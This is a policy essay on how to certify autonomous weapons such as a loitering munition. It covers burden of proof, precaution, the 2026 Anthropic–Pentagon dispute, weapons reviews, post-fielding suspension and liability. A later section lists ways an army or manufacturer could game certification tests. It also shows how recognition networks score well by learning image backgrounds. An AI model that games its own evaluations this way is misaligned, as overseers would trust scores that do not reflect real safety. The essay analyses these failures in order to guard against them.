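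Repeated approvals can also let the error rate climb if testers compare each version only with the one before it. With a margin of half a percentage point and 9,700 vehicles for each version, a version whose true error rate is 0.1 percentage points higher still passes about five times in eight. Ten such updates would raise the rate from 2% to 3%, even though every version passed its test. Four updates that each used the whole margin would raise it to 4%, but that is much less likely because each would have only about a 5% chance of passing.

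Testers can prevent this drift by comparing every version with the original human baseline instead of with the previous version. They should tighten the baseline if operators improve but not relax it if operators get worse, since crews may lose practice at recognising tanks once the munition does most of the searching.

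## Who must prove what, and which rule applies until they do

Suppose testers fly the loitering munition past 200 civilian vehicles and it wrongly selects three. The army knows that its human operators wrongly select 2% of such vehicles, so they would have selected about four. The munition looks slightly better, but one with the operators' error rate would do at least this well about 43% of the time. An army required to prove that the munition is better than people would therefore fail, as would critics required to prove that it is worse. Whether the munition may fly then depends on what the rule allows when neither side has proved its case.

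### What "burden of proof" covers

People who argue about the burden of proof often run several questions together. One is who must bring the evidence, the army or its critics. Another is how strong the evidence must be. On the balance of probabilities, the usual standard in civil courts, three mistakes in 200 might just be enough. At 95% confidence, a munition with a true error rate of 1.5% would need a test on about 4,400 vehicles to have an 80% chance of passing. A rule also needs a default, which settles what the army may do while the evidence is missing. (Doubt about a single vehicle is a separate matter, which the engagement cut-off handles.)

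The default often matters most, because good evidence is slow and expensive to gather. If a munition's trial takes a year and the war lasts eight months, the default alone determines whether the munition can be used during the war, regardless of who had to provide the evidence or how strong it had to be.

The default also affects whether anyone collects the evidence. An army that may fly the munition until the evidence is in has little reason to pay for thousands of test passes that could get the munition grounded. Critics can't run the trial because they don't have the munition, its software or recordings of the roads. This is the best reason for making the army provide the evidence, and it should persuade even someone who expects the munition to do well.

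Human operators also benefit from a default, because armies let them approve strikes without first measuring their error rate. A human control mandate that relies on approval would continue this practice. Long experience with human crews is some justification for it, but that experience includes the strikes in Uruzgan and Kabul that mistakenly killed civilians.

### Moratoria and the freedom to act

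In her Technology and Society article, Cummings puts the burden of proof on industry and on the armed forces that buy its weapons. Both would have to certify that a weapon was safe and protected against hacking, under international standards that did not yet exist. She also wants to end the indemnity that protects American manufacturers when their weapons cause accidents on the battlefield. A company that had to pay for such accidents would have a reason to look for faults before selling the weapon.

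Cummings opposes a ban, but she wrote that engineers didn't know how to test such systems. If a weapon must pass a test before use and no adequate test exists, nobody may use it. Her proposal therefore had much the same effect in 2019 as a moratorium on using autonomous weapons against moving targets.

In a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called on each state to declare a moratorium on the testing, production, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of lethal autonomous robots until states had agreed on an international framework for them. The moratoria would depend on that agreement, regardless of how well the weapons performed. States still haven't agreed on a binding framework, so a moratorium adopted on those terms in 2013 would still be in force.

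His moratorium includes testing. If that rules out flying a munition without a warhead past hired tractors, the army can never show that the munition deserves approval. A moratorium meant to last until performance is known therefore has to allow unarmed trials.

Arkin, who hopes that machines will comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do, has supported a moratorium rather than a ban. It would last until someone had shown that the machines perform well enough, so a leading optimist about the technology accepts refusal as the default. He and Heyns could agree to keep the munition out of use today and still disagree completely about what should permit its use.

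Opponents of new rules start from the principle that states may do whatever no rule forbids. They usually cite the *Lotus* case of 1927, which arose when Turkey prosecuted a French officer after a French steamer collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas. France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule permitting the prosecution. The Permanent Court of International Justice disagreed and held that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed, so France had to find a rule forbidding it.

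At the preparatory talks in September 2026, Russia objected to "preventive" restrictions, according to the United Nations transcript. India asked that any framework leave room for legitimate research and avoid stigmatising new technologies. Under Russia's approach, critics have to make a convincing case for restricting the weapons while they remain available. But the most convincing evidence of harm would come from strikes on civilians, and only if somebody investigated them properly.

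*Lotus* is a reasonable guide for a judge who finds no applicable rule, but it doesn't help diplomats decide whether to make one. Existing law also limits the freedom *Lotus* describes, since an attack that violates distinction is unlawful whether or not a treaty mentions autonomous weapons.

### Approving a worse weapon or refusing a better one

A regulator can wrongly approve the munition when it does worse than people, or wrongly refuse it when it does better. Suppose operators examine 1,000 civilian vehicles a month and wrongly strike 20. The munition would examine the same number, and its true error rate is either 1% or 4%. Compared with the operators, it would wrongly strike 10 fewer vehicles a month at the lower rate or 20 more at the higher one. A six-month trial will show which rate is right, and the army has to decide whether to field the munition in the meantime.

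If the army can withdraw the munition when the trial ends, fielding it now spares 60 vehicles if it is good and hits 120 more if it is bad. Fielding it now is expected to do less harm than waiting if the chance that it is good exceeds two thirds.

Now suppose the army would disband its drone crews as soon as the munition arrived and couldn't replace them for five years. A bad munition would hit 1,200 more vehicles than the crews would in that time. If the munition is good, waiting for the trial would still result in only 60 more being hit, because the army could field it six months later. Fielding the munition before the trial would therefore reduce the expected number of vehicles hit only if the chance that it is good exceeded 95%.

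A refusal can also be hard to reverse. If the choice is between fielding the munition now and banning it for five years whatever the trial's results, refusing a good munition means that 600 more vehicles are hit.

| What the army can reverse after six months | Extra vehicles hit if it fields a bad munition | Extra vehicles hit if it refuses a good one | Field now if the chance that it is good exceeds |
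| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either decision | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| Only a refusal | 1,200 | 60 | 95% |
| Only fielding | 120 | 600 | 17% |

The answer also depends on what people believed before the test. The good munition is about 6.7 times as likely as the bad one to make three mistakes in 200. A sceptic who gave the munition a 30% chance of being good should raise that to 74%, and an optimist who gave it 90% should raise that to 98%. Both would now field it if the army could withdraw it later. If fielding committed the army for five years, the optimist would still field it and the sceptic would wait, even though both had reasoned correctly from the same result.

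More testing would bring their beliefs closer together, but that takes time. The army can reduce the disagreement sooner by making its decision easier to reverse. It can keep its crews in practice, buy only a few munitions at first, and accept a certificate that expires unless the full trial succeeds.

The example assumes that the army would attack anyway, so both errors end with the same army hitting civilians. The moral difference between killing people and failing to save them therefore doesn't make one error worse than the other. If the army would hold off instead, the case for waiting is much stronger.

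### Precaution on both sides

The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy. In the mild version that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A stronger version, the Wingspread Statement of 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. For the munition, the mild version would let governments impose limits before anyone had proved that it was worse than people. The strong version would bar its use until the army had proved its case.

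Hehir, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for binding rules, makes the precautionary argument that states should act on autonomous weapons before the technology becomes entrenched in warfare. She also argues that better performance wouldn't remove the danger, because software that can tell friend from foe could also pick out particular people or groups for killing. A test on tractors doesn't measure that risk. If such software spread, withdrawing one army's certificate wouldn't undo that, so her argument is closest to the 95% row of the table.

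The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has raised the best-known objection to the strong form, most fully in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argues that, taken literally, it forbids every option, because regulation and inaction both create risks. A drug regulator that demands long trials protects patients from dangerous drugs but also withholds good drugs from patients who need them now. In Sunstein's view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

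Something similar could easily happen with the munition. If it destroyed a school bus, the attack would be news around the world, whereas the same mistake by a drone crew would draw less attention because people have heard of such mistakes before. Governments might then ground a munition that made half as many mistakes as its operators, and nobody could identify which passengers would have lived if it had stayed in use.

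Sunstein's objection applies to anyone who invokes precaution without counting the deaths that precaution could cause. It doesn't show that the risks of allowing and forbidding these weapons are equal, and he accepts special caution about catastrophic or irreversible harm. Such caution supports refusing, for now, weapons that could spread or that an army couldn't easily withdraw. It is a poor argument for a permanent ban where better machines would save lives, because a ban can also be hard to undo. If a treaty allowed changes only by consensus, one government could keep the ban in force after all the others had accepted the test results.

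For the munition over the farming district, the best default seems to be to refuse approval temporarily, allow unarmed trials, and review the decision on a fixed date. The same caution would achieve less for ships' anti-missile guns, which have a long record in places with few civilians, and it might get a crew killed.

### Anthropic and the US defence department

A 2026 dispute in the United States was partly about which rule should apply by default. The American company Anthropic makes Claude, a general-purpose AI model that works mainly with language and has been used by US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, always prohibited lethal autonomous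 warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal publicly on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but wrote that today's "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable, and that the department had not accepted. The company was still negotiating, but it said the latest contract language had made "virtually no progress" on either restriction, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's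 demands* (2026).

The department's case was mainly about who decides. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's representatives on 24 February and called their concerns "understandable", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. But he said the department had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over it. If the company did not agree by 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and accused the company of trying to dictate how the military fights. In April, Todd Blanche of the Justice Department said operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to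 Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

"All lawful uses" permits any use the law doesn't forbid, whereas Anthropic's terms ruled out autonomous weapons by default. Department policy also requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that this doesn't require a person to approve each strike. As of April 2026, the department was not publicly known to be using Claude or any other frontier model in an autonomous weapon, so the two sides were arguing about a possible future use.

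Anthropic's restriction was not a performance standard, because Amodei's statement gave no error rate, human baseline or test result that would lift it. He also wrote that, without proper oversight, autonomous weapons couldn't be relied on to exercise the judgement of trained troops, so better reliability might not have been enough for him. His claim about reliability concerned frontier AI systems, so a regulator can infer little from it about narrow software that an army has trained to recognise tanks.

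A developer knows its model's weaknesses better than most buyers do, so its warning is useful evidence. But that doesn't obviously entitle the developer to decide what an elected government's armed forces may do until there is better evidence. Anthropic's refusal could bind only Anthropic. The department could buy from someone else, and the company had no technical way to enforce its restriction or see how the department used Claude. A rule that applied to every supplier would have to come from the department or from Congress, which had not legislated on the reliability of the department's AI models.

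Anthropic challenged the government's actions in two courts, under two statutes. On 27 August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and had no sound basis for treating it as a likely saboteur. It added that the department was free to choose another vendor. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the statute in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person". The Washington judges said their question depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported.

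At the hearing in May, one of the two judges who later formed the majority called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They suggested that its unpredictability, together with the department's distrust of the vendor, could justify treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic had cited unreliability as a reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons, while the judges were considering unpredictability as a reason to let the department keep Claude out of all its systems. Neither court had to decide whether any model was reliable enough to select targets.

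The courts also needed a default rule while they considered the case. In April, the Washington court declined to suspend the designation before ruling on it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes a passage that refers to "an active military conflict". Without a suspension, the department could keep removing Claude for more than five months before the judges decided whether it had been entitled to start.

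The California court's permanent injunction still blocks the broader designation, while the September ruling lets the department exclude Anthropic's products from its own work and from work its contractors do for it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

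## Who would certify a weapon, and what would follow after it is fielded

If an army has to prove its munition's performance, a certifying body must judge the evidence and be able to refuse approval. The closest existing arrangements are legal reviews of new weapons and, in the United States and Britain, internal defence rules on autonomy and AI.

### Weapons reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review each new weapon and determine whether using it would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have accepted this duty, and each decides who conducts its reviews. In Britain, military lawyers do. Sweden uses a delegation that includes technical and medical experts as well as lawyers. The United States never ratified the Protocol, but lawyers in its armed services review new weapons under the defence department's own rules.

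In the 2010s, researchers usually counted fewer than twenty states known to have a regular procedure for reviewing weapons. Others may have one they don't disclose, since the Protocol doesn't require states to publish their reviews.

Article 36 sets no numerical threshold. A reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use, which resembles a certified context, and can attach conditions to its approval. If tests showed that the loitering munition mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for armour, one reviewer might approve it for the farming district and another only for open desert, and both could defend their decisions. The reviewer also depends on whatever test data the project office supplies. A state could turn its review into a performance standard by telling reviewers to refuse any weapon that fails to meet a stated threshold.

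### Directive 3000.09, step by step

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which applies to the government rather than to private companies. The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revision added a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group but no major new limits, as Breaking Defense reported. The loitering munition would go through four steps:

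1. Its designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the Directive doesn't make clear what level is appropriate or who decides.
2. Testers must provide "sufficient confidence" that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator. The Directive doesn't say how much confidence is sufficient.
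3. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it.
4. Before fielding, the vice chairman and the under secretary for policy must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the two senior reviews. One is supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles by firing at incoming objects, as a ship's anti-missile guns do. Another is semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. An army could avoid the senior reviews by having an operator approve each of the munition's strikes, even if the operator accepted every suggestion, but the testing duties would still apply. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews for urgent military need, but not the legal review.

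Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the process is. In 2023, Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been through it, according to DefenseScoop (2023).

The department didn't revise the Directive in 2025. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December the department did not appear to have published a new version. According to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), the update should ensure that autonomous weapons stay within the chain of command and operational authorities. That requirement concerns who may give orders to a weapon, so a munition could meet it and still mistake tractors for tanks.

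CSIS also wants the department to treat the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system, which would affect what a certificate covers. If software on a distant server picks out a tank and passes its position to an ordinary missile, reviewers who examined only the missile would find nothing autonomous.

Congress may write parts of the process into law. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would make the review process a legal requirement and set criteria for testing (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. Congress had not passed the bill by 17 November (The Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026).

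### The Pentagon's test office

The Senate bill would give much of the checking to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees the armed services' testing of major weapons. The office can judge a test inadequate and report a weapon's faults to Congress, but it can't forbid the weapon's use.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). He said the office performed redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons.

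The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results a year later. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports the GAO's figures. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, though the office had 45 positions by September 2025. The number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or ended. There are now nearly six programmes for each authorised civilian post, up from about two.

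The office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast routes for new weapons. Its staff warned that the armed services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests. A cheap loitering munition would be a natural candidate for such a route. Staff also reported too little expertise in electronic warfare, which they would need to judge how the munition behaves when jammed. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle. It identified a risk but no case of a faulty weapon reaching troops unnoticed.

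The rank of the office's staff matters as well as their number. GAO found that senior civilians had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programmes, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The cuts removed nearly all of those senior posts. A junior official who finds a fault in a munition's test may still fail to persuade a general who wants the weapon.

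In 2026 the office also removed its annual reports from its public website. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) gives an official's explanation that adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. This is a real concern, since an enemy who knew which tarpaulins fool the munition could use them to protect its tanks. But the office could publish the number of vehicles used in a test, and whether the munition passed, without revealing what fooled it.

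The office can probably still examine a few trials closely, but it seems unable to supervise tests on thousands of vehicles for every new munition. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds, according to Liang. Demand for such tests may grow. US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, says future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

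### Britain's rules on dependable AI

The British defence ministry published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers all the ministry's AI, from office software to weapons, and applies from planning to use and disposal. Defence organisations must name a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams must assess risks, document their evidence and send riskier projects to more senior people for approval.

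This is management-based regulation, as Coglianese and Lazer describe it. The team would have to justify an error rate for the munition, but JSP 936 wouldn't set a maximum, such as 1%. A named officer and a written argument would make a bad decision easier to trace, but the ministry could still approve its own weapon.

### Four possible certifiers

| Certifier | Access to secret data | Independence | Speed in wartime | Power to refuse |
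| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The armed force itself | Full | Low | Days | Complete on paper, weak against its own commanders |
| An independent national authority | Full, if the law grants it | Fairly high | Weeks, or days for emergency approvals | Strong, unless the government overrides it |
| Accredited outside laboratories | Partial, with security clearances | Depends on who pays | Weeks | Can fail a weapon but not keep it out of service |
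| An international body | Very little | High | Months or longer | Only what a treaty gives it |

An armed force that certifies its own weapons already has the data, the test ranges and people who understand the battlefield, but it also wants the weapon, and in wartime it wants it soon. Hegseth's memo of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone weapons shows how this pressure can shape the rules. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, approvers must treat delay as a risk and explain any refusal in writing, and if they don't respond within 30 days, the requester goes to the secretary's office. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

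Some of this is sensible, because drones now threaten bases and shooting one down usually endangers fewer civilians than bombing a road. The memo also calls for legal reviews generally within 10 days, but the 10 days start only once the reviewer has the necessary information, so a reviewer can still insist on proper trials. For the loitering munition, though, a rule that requires officials to give reasons for refusing but not for approving would push a hesitant official towards approval.

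The United States may soon combine the jobs of fielding and testing autonomous weapons even more closely. The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command operating by October 2027 to "rapidly build and sustain" uncrewed weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Senate committee's bill would create a similar command with its own operational test authority (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). A command that Congress judges by how quickly it fields munitions has a strong incentive not to fail them in testing.

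An independent national authority could have the same access to secrets without being responsible for winning the battle. Britain has a similar body for military aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. An inquiry blamed, among other things, a safety review that had become a paperwork exercise, and in 2010 the defence ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate the safety of its aircraft. The authority is part of the ministry but separate from the units that fly the aircraft. A weapons authority would need to be more independent than that, because the people under a munition can't complain about it the way a crew worried for their own safety can.

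Outside laboratories could supply engineers and test ranges that a small authority lacks. A manufacturer that picks and pays its own laboratory can switch to a more lenient one, so the authority should assign the laboratory and make the final decision itself. An international body would be the most independent, but few governments would give it their recognition software, since a leak would help an enemy design decoys. The body could still set common test methods, which Cummings's proposal for international certification standards would need.

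It seems best for a national authority to decide whether to certify a weapon and for cleared laboratories to do much of the testing. In wartime, a minister could approve a munition for, say, 60 days in a narrow context while the full trial continues. The authority should report each emergency approval to the legislature, because ministers could otherwise renew them indefinitely without anyone noticing.

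A human control mandate also needs a certifier, because someone has to test whether an operator can recognize a tractor in the image and stop the strike in time. An army that certifies its own control rooms has the same conflict of interest as one that certifies its own autonomous weapons.

### What to borrow from aircraft and medicines

Aviation regulators approve a particular design with written operating limits, and they can order repairs or ground it. Drug regulators approve a medicine for stated conditions, though doctors in many countries may prescribe it for others. Commanders shouldn't have similar freedom, because a patient can agree to take the risk and go back to the doctor if something goes wrong, while passengers on a bus in the farming district can do neither. An officer who wants to use the munition in snow should therefore need a new approval.

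Both industries also monitor products after approval. Airlines must report serious incidents, and many countries have a separate agency that investigates crashes to find the cause rather than to punish anyone. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, regulators around the world grounded it in March 2019. The US regulator let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed its software and the regulator approved new pilot training. Airlines could use other aircraft in the meantime. An army that had disbanded its drone crews would find a 20-month suspension much harder to accept, which is another reason to keep crews in practice.

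Incident reports can fail to reveal that a product is causing harm when the same harm is common without it. In 2004 the drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx, which millions of people had taken, after a trial showed that long-term use roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Heart attacks are so common that a doctor who saw one had little reason to suspect the painkiller, and the increase became clear only through comparison with patients who weren't taking it. Similarly, wrongful strikes could be so common in a long war that incident reports would not reveal a faulty munition. The army should therefore keep comparing the munition with human crews after fielding it.

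Much else about aircraft and medical certification doesn't carry over to weapons. Investigators can usually reach an aircraft's wreckage, but the evidence of a munition's mistakes is often behind enemy lines. An enemy can also study a weapon's certificate for weaknesses, which gravity and disease cannot do.

### Logs, investigations and suspension

Enforcement starts with an engagement log. For each attack, the munition should record the images it used, its confidence, the engagement cut-off, its software version, its position and whatever it detected near the target. It should also record the vehicles it rejected, so investigators can calculate a false positive rate. The Senate bill would require records of target selection data and logic.

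The munition destroys its own memory when it hits something, so it would have to transmit the log before impact. That needs only a brief one-way signal, which is less demanding than a link for human approval, but the enemy can jam the signal or use it to locate the munition. If the army receives no log, it should treat the attack as unexplained rather than assume it was correct.

Investigators should look into every reported wrongful strike and a random sample of apparently successful ones. They need evidence besides the munition's own images, including reports from residents and aid groups. The Senate bill would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A near miss, such as a munition breaking off its dive two seconds before hitting a bus, may reveal a fault before it kills someone.

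The certificate also needs a rule for when the authority should suspend the munition. Suppose tests predicted one wrongful strike in 200 attacks. The table shows how likely the authority would be to suspend the munition within 200 attacks under three rules. The last two columns assume the munition's real error rate is four times the predicted rate.

| Suspend after this many known wrongful strikes | Munition performs as certified | Four times worse, every mistake found | Four times worse, half the mistakes found |
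| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 26% | 91% | 60% |
| 3 | 8% | 76% | 32% |
| 4 | 2% | 57% | 14% |

A strict rule will suspend a good munition fairly often, but if investigators find only half the mistakes, a lenient rule will almost always leave a bad one in service. Suspending after two known mistakes seems right here, provided the army has another way to attack the tanks and the authority can review the case quickly. During the review, the army could keep using the munition with an operator approving each strike.

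Some events should trigger suspension even if they happen only once. Examples are a strike on a clearly marked ambulance and evidence that enemy crews have started hiding tanks under tarpaulins, a tactic the certificate doesn't cover.

The authority also needs a practical way to stop launches. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose registering AI systems to identified legal persons, who could revoke a system's authority to act. A similar scheme for weapons might require a current digital certificate before each launch, and the certificate would expire after 30 days unless the authority renewed it. Engineers would have to secure the certificates, since an enemy who could revoke them could disable the weapons.

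To get a suspended certificate back, the manufacturer should have to explain the fault and demonstrate the fix on new vehicles. If nobody can find the cause, the authority can exclude the conditions in which the mistakes happened.

Most of this applies to human operators too. An army could log how long each operator looks at an image and how often their approvals turn out to be wrong, then suspend or retrain those with bad records.

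### Who answers for a certified weapon's mistake

If the munition hits a bus, an officer who launched it in snow without approval is easy to blame because he broke a clear rule. So is a manufacturer that hid failed trials, or a certifier that ignored them. Blame is harder to assign when the munition stayed within its certificate and made one of the mistakes expected from the tests. The certifier expected some civilians to die this way and approved the munition anyway. That decision may have been reasonable, but the state made it, so the state should compensate the families even if the attack was lawful. International law clearly requires compensation only for violations.

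In her Technology and Society article, Cummings wants to end indemnity, which in the strict sense means that the government pays a company's legal bill. Companies also have the government contractor defence, which can stop a claim altogether. The Supreme Court set it out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), after a Marine pilot drowned in a crashed helicopter whose escape hatch opened outwards against the water. Under it, a company isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the company warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't.

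Certification could strengthen that defence. If the authority approved the munition's software and its 1% error rate, the manufacturer could argue that it delivered what the government ordered. The argument is weaker if the government specified only the error rate and the manufacturer chose the training images that made the software confuse excavators with tanks. The duty to warn covers only known dangers, so it gives a company little reason to look for new ones, but a certifier can require the company to do so.

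Ending the contractor defence would help injured American troops more than foreign civilians. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried the Aegis combat system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the government and companies involved in building Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims because American law bars suits over the armed forces' combat activities in wartime. Congress would also have to change that rule before foreign civilians could win damages from a manufacturer.

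The purchase contract would be a simpler way to create the incentive Cummings wants. The state would compensate every victim and recover the money from the manufacturer when the munition made more mistakes in its certified context than the tests had predicted. If the certified rate was one wrongful strike in 200 attacks and investigators found six, the manufacturer would pay for five. This would give the manufacturer a good reason to dispute every incident, so the authority, not the manufacturer, should keep the logs.

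## How tests can be gamed and certifiers captured

If certification depended on a munition's test score, the manufacturer and the army that wants to use the munition would both have strong reasons to raise the score. Some ways of raising it don't make the munition any safer.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone tries to use them for control (recounted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The usual version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. In each, a regulator cares about a goal, G, such as few civilians being struck, but can observe only a measure, M, such as a test score.

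In the regressional variant, the score combines real quality with luck (M = G + noise), so choosing the highest score also selects for good luck. If luck accounts for half the variation in scores, a munition that scores ten points above average is likely to be only about five points better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable, so a winning munition needs a retest, just as a top-scoring operator does.

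The extremal variant occurs when a measure tracks the goal over its ordinary range but not beyond it. Cutting a munition's false positive rate from 5% to 1% makes the roads safer, but pushing it almost to zero may produce a munition that hardly ever attacks. If the army then goes back to shelling the roads, more civilians may die.

In the causal variant, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between measure and goal. Suppose munitions that circle longer before attacking make fewer mistakes, but only because careful engineers tend to choose both long circling and good software. If the regulator requires two minutes of circling, a badly designed munition will circle for two minutes and still hit a tractor by mistake.

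The adversarial variant involves someone else with different goals. A manufacturer might train its software on the same tractors the testers use. An enemy might study which vehicles the munition ignores and disguise its tanks to look like them.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes cases where pursuing a measure too far is merely useless from cases where it does harm. It proves that which of these happens depends on the probability of very large gaps between the measure and the goal. An inflated test score does harm if it leads an army to send a munition into traffic that the army would otherwise have avoided.

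### Five places to manipulate a test

An army or manufacturer could improve the loitering munition's result without improving the munition at several points:

- The test scene. If the manufacturer knows the range and the vehicles in advance, its engineers can design for them.
- The human baseline. An army can weaken it by giving the operators poor video or by choosing tired ones.
- The certified context. If the munition does badly on excavators, the certificate can exclude places with excavators. This is honest only if officers can tell where the excavators are.
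- The definition of a target. If "military vehicle" comes to include any lorry that has carried fuel for the army, some false positives become correct answers.
- The engagement cut-off. The munition can pass at a cautious setting and fly at a bolder one.

Some of these problems can arise without dishonesty. Testers may choose a training range because it is convenient, and a commander who lowers a cut-off may sincerely believe that the battle requires it.

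### Recognising the ground instead of the vehicle

Software can exploit a predictable scene even when nobody intends it to. Researchers use MSTAR, a collection of radar images, to test vehicle recognition. Its images of each vehicle type often share a background, according to *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023), so a network can learn to recognise the ground instead of the vehicle. That paper cites an earlier network that trained on background alone and still scored over 40%.

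Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, found a larger effect with a newer network, which named the right vehicle in 99.1% of complete images. Shaya then blacked out the middle of every image, which removed the vehicle and left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames was still right 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A network that saw only the vehicle and its immediate surroundings scored 98.5%, so a high score doesn't require the wider background. But a score of 99% on complete images doesn't measure how much a network relies on that background.

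Accuracy can fall sharply when the scene changes. Shaya trained a network on images of 40 civilian vehicle models from two simple scenes in a newer collection, ATRNet-STAR. The network scored 96.8% on other images from those scenes but 22.8% on images from three cluttered scenes it hadn't seen. Blacking out the background raised accuracy on the unfamiliar scenes to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of the errors. A model that had already trained on about 180,000 radar images did no better.

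Telling 40 models apart is harder than telling a tank from a tractor, and the result comes from a single-author preprint, so 22.8% should not be taken as a munition's accuracy. But researchers warned about MSTAR's shared backgrounds as early as 2004, and the dataset is still the field's main benchmark.

In another of Shaya's experiments, the network had to recognise vehicles at an angle 45 degrees away from its other training images. When it had seen no vehicles at the new angle, it recognised 22.4%. When Shaya added images of most vehicle models at that angle, it recognised only 9.0% of the models left out and mistook most of the rest for models it had seen at that angle. A manufacturer that collected new images of tanks but not of excavators might therefore improve its tank score while making the munition more likely to attack excavators.

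### The Sergeant York gun

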